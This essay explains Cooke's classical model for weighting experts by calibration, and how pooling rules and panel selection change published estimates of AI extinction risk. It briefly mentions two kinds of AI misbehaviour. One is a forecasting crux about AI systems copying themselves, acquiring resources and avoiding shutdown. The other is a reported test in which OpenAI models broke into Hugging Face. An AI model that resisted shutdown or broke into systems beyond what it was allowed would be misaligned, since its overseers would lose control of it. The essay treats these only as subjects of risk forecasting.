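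The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The correct answer was 200, which falls between this imaginary expert's 50th and 95th percentiles. We can learn almost nothing about the expert from one such result, but with ten or more, a pattern begins to appear in where the correct answers fall.

Good seed questions are hard to write. The experts must not know the answers, but they should be able to reason about them. Colson and Cooke advise against almanac questions of the kind RAND used in its Delphi experiments, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better than other people on these, and their results don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Analysts look instead for unpublished data, reports that are about to appear, or unusual breakdowns of existing figures. If reviewers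 don't believe that skill on the seed questions carries over to the target questions, they have no reason to accept the weights. (It is far from obvious that anyone could write convincing seed questions for AI extinction.)

### Scoring accuracy

An expert who gives ten ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. If the expert's probabilities were correct, the chance of three or more misses would be 7%, of four or more about 1%, and of five or more about 0.2%. Such a probability is called a p-value, and the classical model uses one as the expert's statistical accuracy score.

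The actual calculation takes all four intervals into account, as Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, explains. The expected shares of true values are

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

and the observed shares are s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). With N seed questions, the analysts calculate

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

counting any interval with no true values in it as zero. The statistic is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are correct and the questions are independent, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three rather than four because the shares have to add up to 1). The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable would be at least as large as the observed statistic. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

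Imagine that Expert A and Expert B each answer ten seed questions. The table shows their results and three other possible patterns.

| True values in the four intervals | Statistic | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Expert A) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.86 | 0.0031 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Expert B) | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

Expert A has the highest score possible with ten questions, since a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values is slightly too cautious and scores slightly lower. An expert with the pattern 0, 0, 9, 1 has ranges that contain nine of the ten true values, as they should, but medians that are always too low. Expert B's ranges contain only four of the ten true values, which is severe overconfidence.

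Scores fall quickly as misses accumulate. If one of Expert B's misses on each side had been just inside the range, the pattern would have been 2, 3, 3, 2 and the score 56 times higher. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, so one mistaken belief that affects several answers counts against an expert several times.

Forecasting competitions often score each forecast separately and add up the results. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) objects to this with an example of two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days. Both use the same probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, on 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more. A standard scoring rule, where higher is better, gives the perfectly calibrated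 forecaster 0.665 and the badly calibrated one 0.835.

Cooke takes this as a reason to score the whole set of answers together. The example shows that the classical model is designed for people who want to take the stated probabilities at face value, as readers of a published risk estimate usually do. It doesn't show that the standard rule is wrong, because someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be better off with the second forecaster.

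### Scoring information

An expert can be well calibrated and still be useless, by giving ranges so wide that they rule out hardly anything. Analysts therefore also calculate an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a background distribution. The background usually spreads probability evenly over a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. (Analysts use a logarithmic scale for some quantities.) With an even background, the score for one question is

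Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in interval i. An expert's overall score is the average across questions.

Suppose the background runs from 0 to 100. An expert who places their percentiles at 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of about 0.55, and one who places them at 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15, so halving the width of the range here roughly doubles the score. The true value affects the score only because the background has to include it, so an expert can get a high information score while being confidently wrong.

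Information scores are only comparable within a study, because each expert's score depends on the other experts' answers. One expert's extreme answer widens the background range used for scoring, which raises everyone else's score.

### The weight and the cut-off

The analysts multiply the two scores and apply a cut-off:

weight = accuracy × information, if accuracy is at or above the cut-off

weight = 0, if accuracy is below it

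If Expert B is twice as informative as Expert A, the ratio of their weights before any cut-off is 0.83 to 2 × 0.0018, or about 230 to 1. Expert B would have less than half a percent of the total weight, and any cut-off above 0.0018 would reduce that to zero. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy determines which experts get any weight, and information mostly matters between experts who are about equally accurate.

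The cut-off is meant to make honesty the best long-run policy. An expert who reports narrower ranges than they believe, to look knowledgeable, raises their information score. If weight were simply the product of the two scores, a big enough gain in information could make up for the loss of accuracy, but an expert whose accuracy is below the cut-off gets no weight at all. By the expert's own beliefs, too many true values will fall outside the reported ranges, so with enough seed questions their weight is almost certain to be zero. The same will happen to an expert who exaggerates their uncertainty, because too few true values will fall outside. Only an expert whose percentiles match their beliefs can expect to stay above the cut-off however many questions are asked.

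A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The classical model's rule is strictly proper only in the limit, as the number of questions grows, and ten questions is far from that limit. An expert who understood the formulas might gain something by giving answers that differ slightly from what they believe, though it would be hard to work out how without knowing the true values.

The need for honesty requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its level, so the analysts try different levels. At each, they combine the remaining experts into a single distribution and score it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the level at which accuracy times information is highest. Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that give the best combined score, because the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did and because this method would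 encourage experts to game the system.

The analysts take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions instead of averaging their percentiles. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions gives one that covers both ranges.

Analysts can keep each expert's weight the same across questions ("global" weights) or let it vary by question ("item" weights). Item weights are more common in practice. They use the expert's information score for the question at hand, so experts who give a wide range on a subject they know less about automatically have less influence on that question.

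### The weights in a real study

A study of the North American Great Lakes shows how drastic the weighting can be. Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how much damage invasive species brought by ocean-going ships had done there. Colson and Cooke report that nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions were about 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published, including the weight of the commercial fish catch and the number of days people spent fishing for sport.

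All nine experts had strong professional credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to less than two billionths. Only two received any weight. The expert with a score of 0.45 got 65% of the weight, and another, with a score of 0.097 but narrower ranges, got 35%. None of the other seven scored above 0.001.

The accuracy score was 0.044 for the equally weighted combination and 0.93 for the performance-weighted one. The median estimates of damage were similar either way, but equal weighting made the 90% ranges about a third wider on average. The final estimate of losses to fishing and water users was about $138 million a year. For sport fishing alone, the median was $106 million, with a 5% chance of more than $800 million. Policymakers would probably have drawn much the same conclusions from the equally weighted medians, so dropping seven experts mainly made the result look more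 certain.

### How well calibrated are experts?

The Great Lakes panel was not unusual. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, in which 320 experts answered all the seed questions for their panel. Most panels had about ten such questions. Of the 320 experts, 233 scored below 0.05, whereas about 16 would have done so by chance if all had been well calibrated. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001.

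The data later grew to 49 studies and 530 experts, and Cooke reports that only 140 of the experts scored above 0.05. So about three-quarters of them gave probabilities that a standard statistical test would reject. Stating a good 90% range is a separate skill from knowing the subject, and few people get feedback on it, so a low score doesn't mean an expert is a poor scientist. But such low scores are a serious problem for any elicitation that takes probabilities from unscored experts.

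About 80% of the 33 studies had at least one well-calibrated expert, meaning one with a calibration score above 0.05, and about two-thirds had two or more. These experts are hard to identify without a test. Colson and Cooke cite earlier research in which weighting experts by their scientific citations could produce combined judgments with unacceptably low accuracy. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not measured performance. Fame in machine learning is therefore weak evidence that someone's probabilities are well calibrated.

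### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Performance weighting scores much better than equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that, across the 33 studies, item weights gave a higher accuracy score than equal weights in 26, a higher information score in 32, and a higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 31. The combined score with item weights was on average 3.9 times the score with equal weights.

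This isn't very impressive, because the experts were weighted by how well they did on the same questions. A better test is how the weighted combination does on new questions. Ideally these would be the target questions, but researchers later observed the answers in only two of the 45 studies in an earlier database. They usually use cross-validation instead, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

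Robert Clemen (2008) first raised this problem. According to Cooke, Clemen took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14. By chance alone, it would do at least that well about 21% of the time, so this was weak evidence of any benefit. Lin and Cheng used the same technique and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40.

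Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, so their combined probability of heads is 50%. If one tails is then removed, weights based on likelihood become 4 to 1 in favour of the expert who expects heads. The combined probability of heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tails that was removed. Removing a heads has the opposite effect, so in either case the weights shift towards the expert who predicted the missing result badly.

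The example is simpler than the classical model and uses different weights, but Cooke seems right about the direction of the bias. However, the reply also gives a reason to doubt the method. Removing one question out of 20 or so causes trouble only because it can change the weights a lot, which means the weights are unstable.

Later researchers held back more questions at a time. Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Ten seed questions can be split this way in 45 ways. Cooke and colleagues repeated the analysis with 49 studies.

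| Test | Studies | Performance weighting ahead | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions used to set weights (item weights) | 33 | 31 | 3.86 |
| Held-back questions (global weights) | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Held-back questions (global weights) | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting winning at least 42 of 49 comparisons would be about 2 in 10 million, so its advantage in the combined score is very unlikely to be a fluke. But the advantage is less than half the size that the original questions suggested, and it varies a lot. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weighting looked better on the original questions but scored less than half as well as equal weighting on the held-back ones. In the Great Lakes study, the combined score with performance weights was more than ten times the equally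 weighted score on the original questions, but only 1.02 times on the held-back ones.

### Where the advantage comes from

Performance weighting is less accurate than equal weighting on held-back questions. In the 49 studies, its average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Its combined score is still higher because its ranges are narrower.

Cooke and colleagues regard the loss as modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average only about 0.5 and individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands or millions. This is reasonable, but the test is also weak. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing, and an overconfident combination will often get both right, which could make the narrower combination look better than it is. When Colson and Cooke held back half the questions instead of a fifth, performance weighting won in 22 of the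 33 studies and its average ratio fell to 1.28. They argue that the weak test affects both methods equally, and that the weights are better when a fifth is held back because eight questions identify good experts better than five do. The weak test and the better weights probably both contribute to the difference.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. An engineer choosing the thickness of a pipe can save money with a narrower range, but someone estimating an unprecedented risk may care much more about avoiding overconfidence, which gives equal weighting some appeal.

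Narrower ranges are not the only benefit. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. (These reuse the same few hundred questions over and over, so the total is much less impressive than it sounds.)

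Cooke and colleagues compared best guesses in another way, using the original questions. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted distributions, so errors from equal weighting were only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting. Most of the improvement in best guesses came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions instead of averaging medians, which requires no seed questions.

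Cooke co-authored most of this evidence, and Mazzuchi has worked both with Cooke and on the 62-study analysis. The data are public, so sceptics can run their own tests, but their results haven't always matched. Colson and Cooke complain of "disturbing inconsistencies" between researchers' cross-validation programs, and found minor errors in the one they adopted.

### Few questions and a lot of luck

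Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe (2015) argued more broadly that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because it is difficult to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise to base them on. The usual number of seed questions makes this a serious worry.

Cooke has calculated how often a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, would by luck get a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated expert. This happens 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time, even 50 seed questions are not enough to distinguish that expert statistically from a perfectly calibrated one.

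Cooke answers that the studies are designed to find large differences between experts, and that such differences are common. This is true, but it supports a cruder method than his, in which analysts could drop the experts who fail badly and weight the rest equally. Ten questions are enough to identify most of the very bad experts but not to rank the good ones reliably, so when two reasonably good experts get weights of 70% and 30%, the difference may be mostly luck. None of the comparisons above tests the cruder method.

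Luck also makes the weights unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, eight experts answered 23 seed questions, and one of them received 77% of the weight. When Cooke recalculated the weights with each question removed in turn, that expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different selections of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the share ranged from 0% to 100%.

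Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports performance weighting as a method but doesn't validate the weights in any particular study. Someone who commissions a single elicitation gets one set of weights and can't average over 49 panels.

### One expert with all the weight

One expert received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies under item weighting, and in 15 under global weighting. A panel of a dozen specialists can therefore end up publishing one person's opinion, which seems to defeat the purpose of having a panel. This would be especially awkward for a multidisciplinary panel, because one expert would have to represent every discipline.

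Colson and Cooke respond that when performance weighting relies on the best expert alone, adding more experts usually just dilutes that expert's answers. The evidence partly supports them. In the 49 studies, the average ratio on held-back questions was 2.0 where performance weighting relied on the best expert alone, and 1.4 where it didn't. The method works best when the panel includes an outstanding expert. Cooke also insists that experts with no weight have not been rejected. Analysts can recalculate the result without the top expert, and if the others produce a similar answer, the original is more credible.

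This is statistically defensible, but a critic who dislikes the result has only one person to discredit. Analysts can partly protect themselves by also publishing the equally weighted result, as those in the Great Lakes study did.

### The random expert hypothesis

Much of the dispute is about whether experts' scores reflect lasting differences between them. The scores might instead differ because some experts were tired or happened to get questions that suited them. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it by shuffling answers between experts.

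To test whether differences in experts' scores are only luck, researchers can shuffle the experts' answers. With 15 experts and ten seed questions, they randomly reassign the 15 real answers to each question among 15 imaginary experts. If the differences are only luck, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer, and the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. If some experts really are better, shuffling mixes their good answers with other people's bad ones. Because accuracy scores drop sharply after a few misses, most of the imaginary experts will then do badly, and the panel's average score will fall.

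The researchers shuffled the panel in each of the 49 studies 1,000 times. If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average accuracy would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in about two or three studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion of happening by chance. They estimate that the hypothesis might still hold in about a fifth of the studies, where the experts are all about equally good or equally bad.

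This is convincing evidence that the differences between experts reflect more than luck on individual questions. The test can't distinguish lasting differences in skill from a bad day that affected all of an expert's answers, though this hardly matters for weighting if the expert answers the target questions on the same day. Shuffling seed questions also can't show that skill on them carries over to target questions of a different kind.

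Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that rejecting the hypothesis also means rejecting the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if analysts measure it too poorly for weighting to help. Weights based on poor measurements can do worse than equal weights. Only direct comparisons on held-back questions can show whether the measurements are good enough, and those comparisons favour performance weighting by a smaller margin.

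Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi make a better point about the burden of proof in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019). They complain that people who average experts equally never have to defend the practice, because nobody can show that it is wrong without performance data. Equal weighting is also a choice, and when three-quarters of experts fail the calibration test, it needs a defence as much as any other weighting.

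Analysts who distrust the weights can still use seed questions to score the equally weighted combination. In the 33 studies, that combination's accuracy score never fell below 0.04, although most individual experts scored far lower. It scored better because averaging overconfident experts who disagree produces a wide range. Colson and Cooke suggest using cross-validation to choose a method for each study. If performance weighting does better than equal weighting on the original questions but worse on the held-back ones, the analysts may have good reason to use equal weights.

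## How much do the choice of experts and the pooling rule change the number?

Analysts who have no seed-question scores must still combine the experts' answers into one number, and the formula they choose can change the result severalfold. Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction from AI this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds, another common pooling rule, is equivalent to a probability of 4.0%. A newspaper could correctly summarize the same five answers as a chance of about one in seven or one in 25.

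To get the last figure, analysts convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042, and 0.042 / 1.042 ≈ 4.0%

Real answers about AI can be just as scattered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. Hanania describes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100% and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the spacing were perfectly even, the median would be 3.2% and the mean would be 14.5%.

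### The case for each rule

The mean is the right rule if one of the five experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. Each expert then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the mean of their answers, 15.2%. But the highest answers almost entirely determine the mean. The expert who said 50% contributes about two-thirds of the total, while the three lowest answers together contribute 8% of it. If the expert who said 50% misread the question, that answer alone would keep the mean at 10% or above.

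The median protects against misreadings and deliberate exaggeration. If the two most worried experts both raised their answers to 99%, the median would still be 5%. This is useful when extreme answers are mostly noise, but worrying for a rare catastrophe, because a minority with a good reason for alarm affects the median no more than a minority whose answers are slightly above it.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that, under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies odds. Suppose all five experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 26.9% if the experts update before the analysts average, but 35.0% if the analysts average first and then update the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 11.2% in either order, so it suits experts who have the same evidence but different prior probabilities.

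However, this rule is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the least worried expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure would drop from 4.0% to 1.0%. If that expert had said zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever the other four said. Analysts would have to replace the answers of 0% and 100% in the AI Impacts survey with less extreme values before using the formula, and their choice of values would affect the result.

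| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 15.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Lowest answer changed to one in a million | 15.2% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Highest answer changed to 95% | 24.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Without the expert who said 0.1% | 19.0% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| Without the expert who said 50% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

The mean has another advantage when a study splits catastrophe into separate causes. Suppose three experts consider three causes of extinction, at most one of which can happen. Each expert gives 20% to a different cause and 1% to each of the other two, so all three put the total at 22%. If the analysts pool the estimates for each cause and then add the results, the mean also gives 22%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 8.6% and the median gives 3%. That last figure is about a seventh of the total all three experts agree on, because they disagree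 about which cause is most likely.

The best pooling rule depends on the purpose. The mean is safest for someone worried about ignoring a correct minority, and the median is safest for someone who doubts the quality of the answers. The geometric mean of odds requires experts to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, which is difficult.

### The persuasion tournament

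Removing a single person changes every column in the last two rows of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected evidence on how much the choice of panel matters in practice. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

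One group of participants was superforecasters, and the other was domain experts who had studied at least one of the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

In this tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The AI experts' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Press reports have since presented each figure as the tournament's result. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports only a figure near 3%, without saying which group gave it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports only the 0.38% and attributes it jointly to the superforecasters and "other experts".

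The experts were also more worried about extinction in general. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director reports that domain experts put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. So the two groups may disagree about AI less because of what they know about it than because of how they think about unprecedented events.

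The AI experts' median of 3% might also have been quite different if other experts had accepted the invitation. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement.

Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, and their short-range forecasts later proved about equally accurate. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed. This sensitivity to wording is a good reason not to use the geometric mean of odds with untrained respondents.

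### Eight weeks of argument

One explanation for the failure was lack of time. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe what happened. (A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.)

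The participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned people, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

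Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate didn't cause all of this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

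Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This reluctance to change views is not unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

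### Looking for questions that would settle it

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to each question could be expected to change a person's probability. The calculation relies on the rule that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

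Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic who puts the probability at 1% might have a question, again with a 20% chance of "yes", that would move them to 3.37% if the answer were "yes" and 0.41% if it were "no". At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this informative. Either answer would shift each person's estimate somewhat, but would not bring it close to the other person's.

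One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would become more worried if they saw a real demonstration. Concerned participants would become less worried if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The often-debated near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux.

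The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals they were given, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible, but it makes 11 similar answers from one group much less informative than 11 independent ones, and no standard pooling rule accounts for this.

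Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The groups nearly agreed on this question but differed by a factor of more than 150 on another, so how pessimistic a panel appears depends partly on what the analysts ask.

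The groups also began from different comparisons. Sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Nothing learned by 2030 will show which comparison is right. This is probably why 80 hours of work achieved so little.

### The same question in 2026

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the collaboration soon after GPT-4. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes, together with superforecasters and the general public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The tournament had used almost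 the same definition, so the medians can stand side by side:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

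The 2026 experts' median for 2100 is less than half the 2022 figure, although AI advanced very quickly in between. The change in who was asked is a simpler explanation than experts becoming less worried. The tournament's AI specialists had signed up for months of work on existential risk, while the 2026 panel draws on a wider range of professions. The superforecasters' median for 2100 hardly changed, but their median for 2030 rose tenfold, even though much less time remained.

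The conditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* reports that rapid progress roughly doubled superforecasters' probabilities, as it did experts'. That would put the superforecasters' median near 5% by 2100.

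Assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the expert median by five, while replacing experts with superforecasters only halves it. The experts' median for slow progress is slightly lower than the superforecasters' overall median. Some of the disagreement between panels may therefore be about how fast AI will improve, and new evidence about that arrives every month.

We can't get an overall figure by multiplying each conditional figure by the probability of its scenario and adding up the results, because the panel hasn't estimated those probabilities. In an earlier wave, members estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, and corrected this after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average expert thought that 23% of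 the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but someone could believe that and still be almost certain that progress won't be rapid.

In the ninth wave, superforecasters thought a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, was more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' scepticism is about the jump from a serious accident to hundreds of millions of deaths. Some forecasters argued that smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything on that scale could happen.

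All these answers predate OpenAI's disclosure in late July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, so a later wave could test whether similar sceptics change their estimates.

### Who gets onto the panel

Peer nomination lets a field identify its own experts, but people tend to nominate people they know. Suppose 20% of a field is very worried about AI. Worried members nominate other worried people 80% of the time, and everyone else nominates without regard to opinion. If analysts ask a representative group for one name each, 32% of the nominees will be worried (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If those nominees then nominate others, the share among the new nominees rises to 39%. A close-knit group of optimists would instead skew the panel toward optimism.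 Referrals did not harm the adversarial collaboration, which needed concerned participants, but they would distort a study meant to represent a whole profession. Peers' opinions of one another are also a poor guide to calibration, as results from Cooke's panels show.

Quotas by discipline prevent one profession from filling every seat, but the choice of quotas can affect the result as much as the pooling rule. Suppose machine-learning researchers average 10% and everyone else averages 2%. The panel's mean is 8.4% if machine-learning researchers hold 80% of the seats and 3.6% if they hold 20%, so whoever sets the quotas has largely chosen between those figures before anyone answers. Quotas are still better than leaving the mix to chance, provided the analysts publish them in advance and show what other mixes would have given.

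Self-nomination takes few resources and reaches people the organisers have never heard of, but it can produce a panel like the Harvard audience, whose mean estimate was 50.5%. A study that recruits in several ways, as the MIT Delphi panel did, can at least compare answers by recruitment route, and it should tell readers if volunteers are much more worried than the people the organisers approached.

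People with good forecasting records also disagree with one another, even though measured accuracy looks like a more objective basis for choosing experts. The Irish Times reports that in 2023 a group of nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% probability to an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. That is about 14 times the superforecasters' 2.1% in the tournament. The period is a century longer than the tournament's, which makes a catastrophe more likely, but the threshold is much higher than the tournament's 10% of humanity, which makes it less likely. In the same article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

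Discussion and careful reasoning improve experts' answers, but the time they take makes it harder to recruit a representative sample. AI Impacts kept 1,580 responses from the latest edition of its questionnaire, which takes minutes to complete. The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants, and someone who thinks AI extinction is a silly idea is unlikely to spend two working weeks on such a project. The people who do agree to take part may be unusually open to strange possibilities or keen to refute them.

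A panel of language models also needs a rule for choosing its members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, one from each model family, and reports their median. When the dashboard launched in September 2026, all four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with 2% and 5% for the human experts. The individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two answers must sum to about 12%, which puts the mean of all four at about 5.3%. Using the mean instead of the median would therefore have made little difference to this panel's 2050 figure.

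### One figure or several?

For the adversarial collaboration, the mean of the two groups' final medians is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. Neither is close to what either group believed. A single pooled figure from such a panel mainly reflects whom the organisers invited, because the mean depends almost entirely on the ratio of sceptics to concerned participants. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, it would be about 5%.

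Publishing each group's answers separately avoids this, and is more defensible as long as the organisers define the groups before anyone answers. Superforecasters and computer scientists qualify because they are defined by track record or profession, which don't depend on a person's opinion of AI. The organisers chose the sceptics and the concerned for their disagreement, so those groups don't qualify. Their medians are useful for studying why people disagree, but don't estimate the views of two professions.

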